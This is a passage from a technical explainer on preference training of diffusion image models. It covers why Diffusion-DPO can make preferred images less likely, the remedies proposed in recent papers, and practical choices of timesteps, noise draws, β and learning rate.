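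The human study would have to be large. If people really preferred one loss's images 52% of the time, a study would need about 4,900 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With 450 comparisons, it would have the same chance only if the true preference were about 57%. RankDPO and pairwise DPO differed by 0.42 points in prompt score when they trained on the same data, so a small study might well fail to detect a difference between them.

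## When training makes the preferred images less likely

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the difference between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards, so a model that has improved and a model that has got worse can have the same loss. Take the pair from the earlier example, with β = 2000 and two possible results of training:

| | Before training | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
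| Error on the winner | 0.1203 | 0.1200 | 0.1206 |
| Error on the loser | 0.1500 | 0.1502 | 0.1508 |
| Implicit reward of the winner | 0 | +0.0003 | −0.0003 |
| Implicit reward of the loser | 0 | −0.0002 | −0.0008 |
| Scaled margin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

In result 1, the model has become better at denoising the winner. In result 2, an example of likelihood displacement, it has become worse at denoising both images, but the loss has improved by exactly as much because the error rose more on the loser than on the winner. A higher denoising error is only indirect evidence that an image has become less likely, but it is the best evidence available during training.

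### Why the winner's error can rise

Each update lowers the winner's error and raises the loser's, and the two aims can conflict. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two errors. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by −k(g_w − g_l), where k is the learning rate times β(1 − p). To first order, the errors then change as follows:

change in err_w ≈ −k(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in err_l ≈ +k(‖g_l‖² − g_w·g_l)

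change in (err_l − err_w) ≈ k‖g_w − g_l‖²

The last quantity is never negative, so the margin grows whatever happens to the winner's error. The winner's error rises whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's to be longer. Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Then g_w·g_l = 1.2, the winner's error rises by 0.2k, the loser's rises by 1.05k, and the margin grows by 0.85k.

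We expect the directions to be similar because both images depict the same prompt. Two pictures of a dog on a beach share fur, sand and often a layout, and the network denoises them with many of the same weights. Training that makes the network worse at denoising the rejected picture therefore also makes it worse at denoising the preferred one.

The loser's gradient also tends to become larger than the winner's. Other things being equal, the gradient of a squared error grows with the error, so each update that raises the loser's error also increases its gradient for the next update. The weight 1 − p shrinks as the margin grows, which slows this process, but it scales both gradients equally and so can't correct the direction of the combined update.

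Errors also have much more room to rise than to fall. A pretrained model already predicts ordinary images almost as well as it can, and even the best prediction leaves some error, but nothing limits how badly a model can denoise the loser. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point with geometry. If a prediction moved to a random point in an n-dimensional ball of radius R around the correct answer, it would land within distance r of that answer with probability (r/R)^n. For r/R = 0.99 and 1,000 dimensions, that is about 1 in 23,000. Few of the possible changes would therefore lower the errors, which matters when the loss constrains only the difference. Gradient updates aren't random draws, though, so this doesn't show that training must raise the errors.

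### What it looks like

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, logged the two errors separately while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. Both errors rose while the margin widened as intended. PickScore and HPSv2 rose early in training, then levelled off or declined, and the images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts.

Du and colleagues saw the same pattern in video, with the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 that animates a starting image. The loss and the multiplier β(1 − p) dropped sharply while the errors on both winners and losers rose sharply. The videos developed a grid-like blur. Training all the weights made the problem worse and often produced grid artefacts, solid blue frames or flickering. Training only a set of added weights (LoRA) prevented collapse if that set was not too large.

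A chart of the loss alone would make both runs look successful. The program already computes s_w and s_l, so plotting them separately requires no extra computation. The plots should show averages over many pairs, because a single timestep and noise sample gives little information. If both averages fall steadily below zero, the model is widening the margin while making the preferred images less likely.

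### Adding a supervised loss on the winner

The simplest remedy is to keep training on the winner in the ordinary way as well. Reg-DPO, the method that Du and colleagues propose, adds the winner's denoising error to the preference loss:

L = −log σ(β(s_w − s_l)) + r · err_w

The gradient now weights the winner by β(1 − p) + r and the loser by β(1 − p). Du and colleagues call β(1 − p) the DPO gradient ratio. In plain DPO, this ratio fell rapidly and left the model far from the reference with almost no gradient to bring it back. With the supervised term, the winner still contributes to the gradient when the ratio is small.

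By default, r equals the gradient ratio at each step, which doubles the winner's weight. The winner's error can still rise, but only if g_w·g_l exceeds 2‖g_w‖². In the example above, the error would fall by 0.8k instead of rising by 0.2k.

To find a suitable r, Du and colleagues tried five fixed values from 25 to 500 and four multiples of the gradient ratio. Training remained very unstable with r = 25 or a fifth of the ratio. When r was at least about 125, or at least equal to the ratio, the curves were smooth and the winners' errors fell below the reference model's. The gradient ratio fell only from about 125 to 90 when r was equal to it, whereas it fell to nearly zero when r was a fifth of it.

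The training pairs in the main tests needed no human labels, because each winner was a real video and a model generated each loser from the same first frame and description. Training used 4,932 such pairs showing human activity, and annotators compared the results on 495 test cases. They rated the visual quality of Reg-DPO's video higher than plain DPO's in 262 cases and lower in 129, with 104 ties. Against supervised fine-tuning alone, they rated it higher in 258 cases and lower in 142, with 95 ties, so including the losers in training had some benefit.

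The drawback is that the model becomes more like its training videos, including in unintended ways. Supervised fine-tuning alone made the generated videos more static, lowering an automatic measure of motion from 0.521 to 0.469, while Reg-DPO scored 0.543 and plain DPO 0.568. In the test of different r values, on a more varied dataset, the motion score fell from 0.682 for the original model to 0.672 with the default setting and 0.622 with r = 500.

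Reg-DPO also depends on the winners being better than what the model already makes. Real videos meet that condition, but many Pick-a-Pic winners are no better than SDXL's own images, so a strong supervised term would probably harm SDXL, as supervised fine-tuning does.

### Capping the loser's error

Another approach is to stop rewarding the model once the loser's error has risen far enough. Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, needed such a limit even though their method has no losing images. They take one good image with its correct caption and have a language model write a similar but wrong caption, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". The preference loss then trains the model to denoise the image better with the correct caption than with the wrong one.

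When the two sides of a pair are the same image with different captions, their gradients should overlap even more than those of two different images. In Xian and colleagues' first experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, sample quality deteriorated after several steps. They therefore clamped the squared error in the negative term, which limits how much a very large error on the wrong caption can contribute.

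With the clamp, the model's images had a higher HPSv2 score than the original model's on 79% of HPSv2 test prompts. The supervised fine-tuned model that this training started from reached 76%. Diffusion-DPO from the same starting point, with losing images generated from the wrong captions, fell to 59%. The two preference methods used different pairs, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the clamp.

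Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, give an explicit formula for a cap, which they used to stabilise Diffusion-DPO as a baseline for training robots. Let d = −s_l be the rise in the loser's error above the reference model's. Then

L = −log σ(β[s_w + min(d, κ)]) + penalty(max(d − κ, 0))

Up to κ, this is the ordinary loss. Above κ, a higher error on the loser no longer widens the margin, and the penalty pushes that error back down. The model can then lower the preference loss only by reducing its error on the winner. Rho and colleagues report that this cap, together with gradient clipping and averaged weights, made training substantially more stable.

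A cap takes little computation, but it doesn't protect the winner until the loser reaches the cap, and κ has to suit the scale of the errors. The robot experiments used κ = 0.02 with β = 1. In the image example, where β = 2000 and the differences are around 0.0005, a cap of 0.02 would have no effect until the loser had added 40 to the scaled margin, and the loss would be practically zero long before then. A cap of 0.0005 would limit the loser's contribution to 1.

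### Scaling down the loser's gradient

Diffusion-SDPO acts directly on the condition that makes the winner's error rise. Fu and colleagues multiply the loser's gradient by a factor λ, so that the winner's error changes by −k(‖g_w‖² − λ g_w·g_l). When g_w·g_l is positive, this is zero or negative as long as

λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w·g_l)

In the example with g_w·g_l = 1.2, the limit on λ is 0.83. When g_w·g_l is zero or negative, the loser's update does not make the winner less likely, so λ stays at 1.

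Computing the two full gradients for every pair is slow, so Fu and colleagues replace them with the error vectors (the predicted noise minus the true noise for each image), which are already available. To allow for the approximation, they multiply the limit by 1 − μ, with μ = 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 on SDXL, and keep λ between 0 and 1. This version lengthened a training step from 183 to 184 seconds. The version with full gradients took 314 seconds and 11% more memory, and reached almost the same PickScore (0.2176 against 0.2174).

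All the models below were trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and tested on the HPSv2 prompts:

| Training | PickScore, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.047 | 0.2290 | 0.905 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.662 | 0.2228 | 0.853 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.171 | 0.2288 | 1.016 |
| Diffusion-DPO with scaling | 0.2174 | 0.621 | 0.2308 | 1.033 |

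On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the scaling helps a great deal, but the result is hardly better than supervised fine-tuning on the winners. This is not surprising with μ = 0.9, because if the two error vectors were identical, λ would be 0.1 and the update would come almost entirely from the winner. SDXL gives better evidence for the method, because supervised fine-tuning makes that model worse and the scaled loss improves it. But the gains there are small, and all these scores are automatic.

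The scaling added little to DSPO, which has no separate term for raising the loser's error. On automatic scores, DSPO with the scaling beat plain DSPO in only 52% of comparisons on average, while Diffusion-DPO with the scaling beat plain Diffusion-DPO in 68%. This supports the explanation based on the loser's gradient.

The guarantee that the winner's error won't rise holds only for small steps and exact gradients, and it covers only one pair at a time. Training on the loser of one pair can still raise the error on the winner of another, because all pairs share the same network.

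### Keeping updates near real images

Denoising errors have a direction as well as a size, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that some directions are much more harmful than others. Almost every random array of pixels looks like static. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface, called the image manifold, within the space of all arrays. Moving along this surface turns one plausible picture into another, but moving off it distorts the picture.

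Wang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy experiment. They trained a small diffusion model on points from a circle placed in a 32-dimensional space. For each preference pair they drew one point from each half of the circle, with the right half always the winner. An ideal method would move the model's samples to the right half of the circle. Diffusion-DPO and two related methods shifted the samples to the right, but many ended up off the circle, where there had been neither winners nor losers. Wang and colleagues' own method, APO, kept the samples close to the circle.

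APO changes how the loss measures an error vector δ. Let J be the Jacobian of the reference model, a matrix that describes how its noise prediction changes when the noised image changes slightly. APO replaces ‖δ‖² with

R(δ) = ‖δ‖² + λ‖Jᵀδ‖²

The reference model's prediction changes quickly when an image moves off the manifold and slowly when the image moves along it, so errors in off-manifold directions count for more. With λ = 0.8, an error in a direction where J has a singular value of 10 counts 81 times as much as an error in a direction where the singular value is zero. The method estimates the extra term by adding a tiny random change to the noised image and evaluating the reference model once more.

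The case for APO rests on its results, because the formula doesn't make it obvious that its new measure should prevent drift. The measure penalises off-manifold errors more heavily in the winner's prediction, but it also rewards them more heavily in the loser's, because the loser's error enters the loss with the opposite sign. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two weighted errors, so both can rise together.

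With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 prompts, APO scored 0.689 on ImageReward, compared with 0.343 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.394 for Diffusion-SDPO. Wang and colleagues also tracked FID, which measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real photographs. FID rose during training with Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-SDPO but fell from about 20 to 16.65 with APO. In a study of SDXL images with 40 participants, people preferred APO's images for realism in 78% of comparisons.

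Part of the improvement could come from other settings, since APO used β = 500 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, well below the usual values for Diffusion-DPO. Each APO step took about a fifth longer than a Diffusion-DPO step, but training needed 900 steps instead of about 2,000, which roughly halved the total time. The method also adds a constant, λ, that needs tuning. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 lowered ImageReward from 0.689 to 0.571.

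### When a less likely winner is acceptable

Training should make some preferred images less likely. Under the optimal model p*, an image's log-ratio is r/β − log Z(c), which is negative when its reward r is below β log Z(c). In the first section's example, β = 1 and log Z(c) = 0.16, so if two dull pictures have rewards of 0.1 and 0, the better one should become about 6% less likely and the other about 15%. A person choosing between two poor images still has to pick a winner, but a good model should make fewer images like either of them.

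Displacement can also accompany real improvement. In the run that Fu and colleagues logged, the scores improved at first even though the model's errors on the preferred images were not falling. The public Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beats the original model in 67% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores.

Training has still worked if the probability lost by the preferred images goes to better ones. But the loss contains no information about images outside the dataset, so the probability can just as well go to saturated or distorted ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for language models that shows how weakly the loss constrains where probability goes. The DPO loss follows from the usual objective, whose penalty covers all possible answers, but it also follows from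 one whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under the second objective, if some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as the recorded ones, the best model reduces the probability of every recorded answer, including the winners, to at most 1/e (37%) of its original value.

If t is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, the KL penalty on that answer is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 37% of the old probability. Pipano and colleagues replace this penalty with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability hasn't changed. In the resulting loss, β is divided by t, so halving the preferred answer's probability doubles the effective β and strengthens the resistance to a further fall. They report less displacement and competitive performance. A diffusion model can't use this loss directly, because the loss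 needs the exact value of t and denoising errors only approximate log t.

### Why ranking more images doesn't prevent it

The Plackett–Luce loss has the same weakness as the pairwise loss, because it does not change when every implicit reward in the list falls by the same amount.

A list can make displacement more likely, because the Plackett–Luce loss pushes the worst image down harder than it pushes the best one up. Suppose every other image's gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the best image's, and the worst image's gradient is twice as long as the others. At the start of training, the best image's error then rises by 0.96 for each unit of upward push on that image, compared with 0.60 under a pairwise loss on only the best and worst images. These figures depend on the assumed gradients, but they show that adding images to the list doesn't by itself prevent displacement.

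A finite target helps only if it applies to each image separately. GDRO's softmax loss sets a finite target for the differences between implicit rewards, but it too stays the same when all the rewards fall by the same amount. With Diffusion LAIR's quadratic penalty, the loss rises by λa² if every implicit reward in a list is below its target by the same amount a, so training pushes all the rewards back up.

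This limits displacement but doesn't rule it out, because one network has to meet the targets of many lists at once. It also works against drops in likelihood that should happen. LAIR's targets average zero in every list, so when all the images in a list are poor, the best one still gets a positive target and the model learns to make more images like it.

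## Choosing timesteps, noise samples and penalty strength

All the losses so far depend on implicit rewards. An implicit reward should be averaged over all timesteps and noise samples, but an ordinary training step estimates it from one draw of each, so the estimate is noisy.

### Noise inside the sigmoid

Diffusion-DPO applies −log σ, a convex function, to the noisy margin, so this noise also raises the average loss. If the loss were a plain sum of implicit rewards, the noise would average out over many updates.

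Suppose a pair's true scaled margin is 1, but a single draw gives either 4 or −2 with equal probability. The loss at the true margin is 0.31, but the two draws give losses of 0.02 and 2.13, which average 1.07. The average gradient weight is also too high, at 0.45 instead of 0.27, so training weights the pair as if the model had learned less about it than it has.

The loss from a single draw of timestep and noise is an unbiased estimate of the upper bound that Diffusion-DPO minimises, but on average it overestimates the loss on the averaged margin.

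Averaging several draws before applying −log σ reduces both the noise and the excess. In the example, the average loss falls from 1.07 with one draw to 0.69 with two, 0.51 with four and 0.42 with eight. A larger batch of pairs makes the gradient steadier but doesn't reduce the excess in each pair's loss.

### More draws, and the same draws for both models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, analyse this problem for LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that generates text by diffusion. Its forward process masks words instead of adding noise, and the network learns to fill them in. As with images, the DPO loss uses a bound in place of the exact likelihood, here estimated from random timesteps and maskings. They prove that the variance of the estimated margin sets an upper limit on both the bias and the extra variance of the loss, and they reduce the margin's variance in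 three ways.

The simplest way to reduce the variance of the estimate is to average more draws. Spreading the draws over different timesteps also helps. Let B be the variance between timesteps and W the variance between draws at one timestep. Averaging four draws at four separate timesteps gives a variance of (B + W)/4, while averaging four draws at the same timestep gives B + W/4.

The third measure is to give the trained model and the reference model the same draws. Suppose an image's denoising error varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 from draw to draw. With separate draws for the two models, the scaled margin of a pair at β = 2000 would have a standard deviation of 40, far larger than a true margin of 1. With the same draws, most of the variation cancels. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9999, the margin's standard deviation falls to 0.4.

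Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs with different sampling schemes. Before preference training, the model scored 78.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Timesteps | Maskings per timestep | Same draws for both models | Variance of the margin | Variance of the gradient | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1% |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4% |
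| 2 | 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3% |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8% |
| 8 | 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 1 | No | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0% |

Preference training added 1.5 points with one draw and 4.7 with eight. The three schemes with four shared draws also improved in the order the theory predicts.

Separate draws for the two models raised the variance of the margin almost a thousandfold but lowered the GSM8K score by only 0.8 points. The score on Arena-Hard, which tests answers to difficult user requests, rose from 13.9 to 15.6. One reason the effect was mild is that the gradient weight stays between 0 and 1 however extreme the margin is, so the variance of the gradient rose only about fourfold. A large cut in the margin's variance therefore won't necessarily improve the model by a similar amount.

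Eight draws also take about eight times the computation of one. Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable, since their preference training used less than 0.5% of the computation of pretraining. But they did not test whether using the same computation on more pairs, with one draw each, would have helped as much. Preference training for image models usually shares draws between the trained and reference models already, so the open question there is whether using several timesteps per pair helps enough to justify the extra computation.

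The images for one prompt should share a timestep too. Suppose training has raised the denoising error for both images of a pair by 0.0010 at t = 100 and by 0.0001 at t = 800. The true margin is zero at both timesteps. If the program draws t = 100 for one image and t = 800 for the other, it computes a false difference of 0.0009, which is a scaled margin of 1.8 at β = 2000. A ranked list has the same problem, because an image with a different timestep from the rest could move from last place to first.

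*Curriculum-DPO++* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2026) uses the same noise sample for both images in a pair, as Lai and colleagues do. This adds no computation, but it reduces the variance of the difference between the two implicit rewards only when they tend to rise and fall together across noise draws. If the winner's reward tends to be high on draws where the loser's is low, sharing the sample increases that variance.

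### One label for every noise level

People judge finished images, but Diffusion-DPO applies the resulting preference label at every noise level. The preferred image can have the better layout but worse detail, so the label may be right at high noise, where layout forms, and wrong at low noise, where detail forms. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues) shows two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred one arranges the animals better, but the cat's leg merges with the dog's body, and at low noise the label trains the model to reproduce that flaw.

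*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that in the first version of Pick-a-Pic, nearly half of the winning images have a lower aesthetic score than the loser, and about 40% match the prompt less well according to CLIP. Over 70% are worse on at least one of the two scores. These automatic scores contain errors, so the true share of winners with worse aesthetics or a worse prompt match is probably lower.

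Liang and colleagues' method, Step-by-step Preference Optimization (SPO), gives each denoising step its own preference label. From one noisy image x_t, the model samples four slightly cleaner candidates. A preference model picks the best and worst as the training pair. Denoising then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. When it always continued from the best candidate instead, PickScore fell to 17.87, far below the original model's 20.53.

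Both candidates come from the same x_t, so they differ mainly in small details. The loss compares the probabilities of two single denoising steps. These probabilities have an exact formula, so the loss doesn't need noised copies of a finished image.

The preference model is a version of PickScore that also takes the timestep as input. Liang and colleagues trained it on Pick-a-Pic pairs, adding the same noise to both images and keeping the human label. The method therefore still assumes that the preferred image stays better after noising, but it applies the trained model to new pairs with nearly identical layouts.

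In a study of SDXL with ten participants and 300 pairs of images, SPO's images won 58% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO's on visual appeal and lost 23%, with the rest tied. On GenEval, however, SPO scored 55.2 and Diffusion-DPO 59.6, compared with 53.4 for the original model. One would expect this trade-off because SPO's pairs differ only in detail.

### Scoring noisy images directly

SPO's preference model cannot score a noisy image directly, so SPO first predicts the clean image and then scores the prediction. Because this prediction is blurry at high noise, Liang and colleagues train only at timesteps up to 750.

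Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), the method in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, uses a diffusion model as the scorer. A pretrained diffusion model already takes in noisy compressed images, the timestep and the prompt, so LPO doesn't need to predict a clean image or decode it into pixels. Its reward model compares the diffusion model's internal features with the prompt's text features, much as PickScore compares its two vectors.

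To reduce conflicting labels, the developers trained the reward model on about 169,000 of Pick-a-Pic's 512,000 untied pairs. In each pair they kept, the winner scored at least as high as the loser on two automatic measures of prompt match, and at most slightly lower on aesthetics. LPO then works like SPO, with four candidates per step, but it skips a step if the scores of the best and worst candidates are too close.

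On GenEval, LPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.6 to 48.4, while Diffusion-DPO reached 43.8. On SDXL, LPO scored 59.3 and Diffusion-DPO 57.8. LPO and SPO train on images from the current model, whereas Diffusion-DPO uses a fixed dataset, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of labelling each step.

The two methods give opposite answers about high noise. The table shows PickScore for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after training on different ranges of timesteps:

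| Timesteps | SPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise only | 20.61 (0–250) | 20.46 (0–200) |
| Low to medium-high noise | 21.43 (0–750) | 21.02 (0–700) |
| High noise only | not tested | 21.54 (750–950) |
| Full range | 19.77 (0–1000) | 21.69 (0–950) |

Adding the highest timesteps to training made SPO worse than the original model, while LPO got most of its benefit from them. The scorer probably explains the difference. High-noise steps matter so much because they determine the image's layout, but training on them helps only if the scorer's labels are reliable there. Neither method gained much from training only on timesteps below about 250, which is consistent with this explanation.

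LPO took 23 A100 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 92 on SDXL, including training the reward model. Its developers report 2,560 hours for Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, which makes LPO 28 times faster. But Karthik and colleagues' figure for Diffusion-DPO is equivalent to 720 hours, and Liang and colleagues report 4,800, so the speed-up could be anywhere from 8 to 52 times.

An LPO reward model works only with generators that compress images the same way as the model it was built from. One built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 also improved Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same compression, but lowered SDXL's GenEval score from 49.4 to 40.9.

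### Weighting the timesteps

A cheaper option keeps the original labels and changes how much each timestep counts. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* divides the timesteps into ten intervals and shows that implicit rewards are much smaller at high noise. With a constant weight, the loss therefore learns less about layout than about detail. The proposed remedy samples high-noise timesteps more often and multiplies the implicit reward by

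λ(t) = 1 + a · norm(σ_t/α_t)

where σ_t/α_t is the ratio of noise to image, norm rescales it over the timesteps, and a sets the strength. The 1 keeps the weight from becoming too small at low noise. This matters because λ(t) multiplies β, so a very small weight would almost remove the penalty for leaving the reference model.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the full method raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate against the original model from 69% to 79% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, according to five automatic scores. It also updates the reference model during training, so not all of this gain comes from the timesteps.

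Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SIPO*, concentrate on the other end of the range. They call the nearly clean timesteps "early", while *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* uses the same word for high noise, so advice about early timesteps can mean opposite things. Their method compares the trained model's denoising step with the step that the forward process implies:

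w(t) = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0)

This is an importance weight, a standard correction for samples drawn from a different distribution than the calculation needs. It is small when the model would be unlikely to take the recorded step. That happens mostly near the clean image, where a step contains so little randomness that even a small error in the predicted noise makes the recorded step improbable. SIPO clips w(t) to a narrow range around 1, then multiplies each pair's loss by it. Clipping makes training steadier by preventing extreme values, but it also means that the weight corrects only part of the mismatch.

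Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic and tracked the implicit rewards. When they used all timesteps, the rewards of both winners and losers fell, which is called likelihood displacement. Leaving out the timesteps below 60 widened the gap between winners and losers, but the rewards of both still fell. When they instead dropped every timestep whose current weight was below 0.9, the winners' rewards rose and the losers' fell.

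They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images it can hardly reproduce, from much stronger generators including FLUX and DALL·E 3. Diffusion-DPO lowered the model's HPSv2 score. Importance weighting prevented this decline but brought no clear improvement.

### Recovering the path by inversion

Instead of adding random noise to a finished image, Inversion-DPO recovers its path by running the sampler backwards. Starting from the clean image, each step is

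x_t = (α_t/α_{t−1}) x_{t−1} + (σ_t − α_t σ_{t−1}/α_{t−1}) ε_ref(x_{t−1}, t − 1)

The exact reverse step would need the noise prediction at x_t, which is not yet available, so the formula uses the prediction at x_{t−1}. This is accurate when neighbouring steps are close together. The path contains no random noise, so for a given image only the choice of timestep varies.

More inversion steps gave better results. On SDXL, going from 20 steps to 80 raised PickScore from 0.228 to 0.232. Li and colleagues also report faster training. With 20 steps, their method reached a PickScore of 0.2247 after 1,000 updates, while their own Diffusion-DPO run took 2,000 to reach 0.2245.

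However, this counts updates and leaves out the compute used for inversion. If an evaluation with gradients takes three times as much compute as one without, a Diffusion-DPO update takes the equivalent of 8 plain evaluations per pair. Inverting two images in 20 steps takes 40 evaluations, and training on one timestep of each path adds about 6. Even with half as many updates, the total would be nearly three times as high. Storing the paths and reusing each for 20 updates reduces inversion to 2 evaluations per update, the same number Diffusion-DPO uses for its reference model.

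DDIM-InPO also uses inversion. Li and colleagues describe it as treating the diffusion model as a single-step generator and fine-tuning only the noisy variables most closely related to the preference. This avoids training on the whole path, which Inversion-DPO tries to recover as accurately as possible.

### Debiased DPO and synthetic labels

Debiased DPO corrects a bias in the labels, not the bias from noise inside the sigmoid. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, consider a dataset in which people labelled a few pairs and a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, labelled the rest. The model's labels tended to favour consistent style and give too little weight to photographic realism, and adding more labels from the same model would repeat that error.

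The loss uses the synthetic label for every pair and then adds a correction from the pairs that people also labelled:

L = average over all pairs of ℓ(synthetic label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [ℓ(human label) − ℓ(synthetic label)]

Here ℓ is the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss, with the winner set by the label. If people labelled a random sample of the pairs, the two synthetic terms cancel on average and only the human preference remains. The cancellation fails if the human-labelled pairs are unusual, for example because the team sent people only difficult cases. It also works less well if the labelling model was trained on the same human labels, since it then makes fewer mistakes on those pairs than on the others.

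Pham and colleagues tested this with 1,250 human-labelled and 3,750 synthetic pairs. SDXL reached a PickScore of 22.57 with the human labels alone, 22.61 when they simply mixed in the synthetic labels and 22.83 with the correction. With human labels on all 5,000 pairs, it reached 22.84. About 20 raters compared the corrected model with the mixed one and, excluding ties, preferred the corrected model's visual quality in 57% of comparisons. On another dataset, where the synthetic labels agreed with people 93% of the time instead of 83%, the correction made little difference to PickScore.

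Half of the pairs in Pham and colleagues' training batches have human labels, so the correction makes the loss for each of these pairs 2ℓ(human label) − ℓ(synthetic label). When the two labels disagree, this loss has no lower bound, and its gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 2 − p, where p is the model's probability for the human choice. An ordinary pair's gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, but this one never falls below 1. Their runs were short, with 1,000 updates for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 for SDXL, which left little time for this to cause harm.

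### Setting β, the learning rate and the batch size

Published values of β differ by a factor of hundreds even among image models:

| Method and model | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, Stable Diffusion with LoRA | 5000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Consistency-DPO, latent consistency model with LoRA | 200 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Inversion-DPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | 2000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
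| SPO, SDXL with LoRA | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first two rows come from Croitoru and colleagues, who use consistency models, a type of diffusion model that needs only a few sampling steps. In the Diffusion-DPO row, β is large partly because it includes the number of timesteps, T. Papers do not always make clear whether β includes T. Croitoru and colleagues' formula multiplies β by T, but with β = 5,000 and T = 1,000, an error difference of 0.0005 would give a scaled margin of 2,500, so their stated β probably already includes T.

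SPO's β multiplies log-probabilities instead of denoising errors, so it is on a different scale. The scale can differ even when the loss is the same, since LPO uses SPO's loss with β = 500. Rho and colleagues used β = 1 for robot control and made each round's starting model the new reference, so their penalty applied only to drift within a round. The safest starting point is the value that comes with the code being used.

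The learning rate depends mainly on which weights are trainable. The LoRA runs in the table use 10⁻⁵ or more, while Pham and colleagues used 10⁻⁷ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for SDXL. Batch sizes range from 32 pairs per update (Croitoru and colleagues) to 2,048 (Jiang and colleagues), with Pham and colleagues using 128 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Small batches suit LoRA on a single GPU, but they average out less of the noise from sampling timesteps in each update.

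β and the learning rate do different jobs. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect on the size of an update. β then acts mostly through the gradient weight 1 − p, by deciding how far the errors must move before a pair stops counting. It also amplifies the noise in the margin. Doubling β quadruples the variance, so it takes four times as many draws to keep the variance where it was.

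Yang and colleagues found that a large β made Diffusion-DPO's updates more cautious, while a small one led to aggressive updates and worse images. Looking at the gradient weights and the images together helps to separate a bad β from a bad learning rate:

| Gradient weight 1 − p | Images on fixed prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 for most pairs | Distorted or oversaturated | β too low |
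| Near 0 or 1 for most pairs after a few updates | Almost unchanged | β too high |
| Near 0.5 for most pairs | Almost unchanged | Learning rate too low, or training too short |

A practical search starts with three short runs using the same learning rate and data, with β at a third of its usual value, at its usual value and at three times its usual value. Each run should record s_w and s_l separately for low, medium and high noise, because an average over all timesteps can hide a failure at low or high noise. If both rewards fall only at low noise, leaving out those timesteps is a better first step than changing β. If they fall at every noise level and every β, the cause is more likely the loser's gradient, whose direction doesn't change with β.

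## Training on images the current model generates

Stored images become less useful as training changes the model, because the model makes fewer images like them and begins to make mistakes that nobody has labelled. A newer model may make better images than the stored ones even before preference training starts, as SDXL seems to when compared with much of Pick-a-Pic.

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* compares two runs that used the same loss to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text. One run used images from the original model, and the other used images from the current model. Both improved on the original model, but the run that used the current model's images did notably better.

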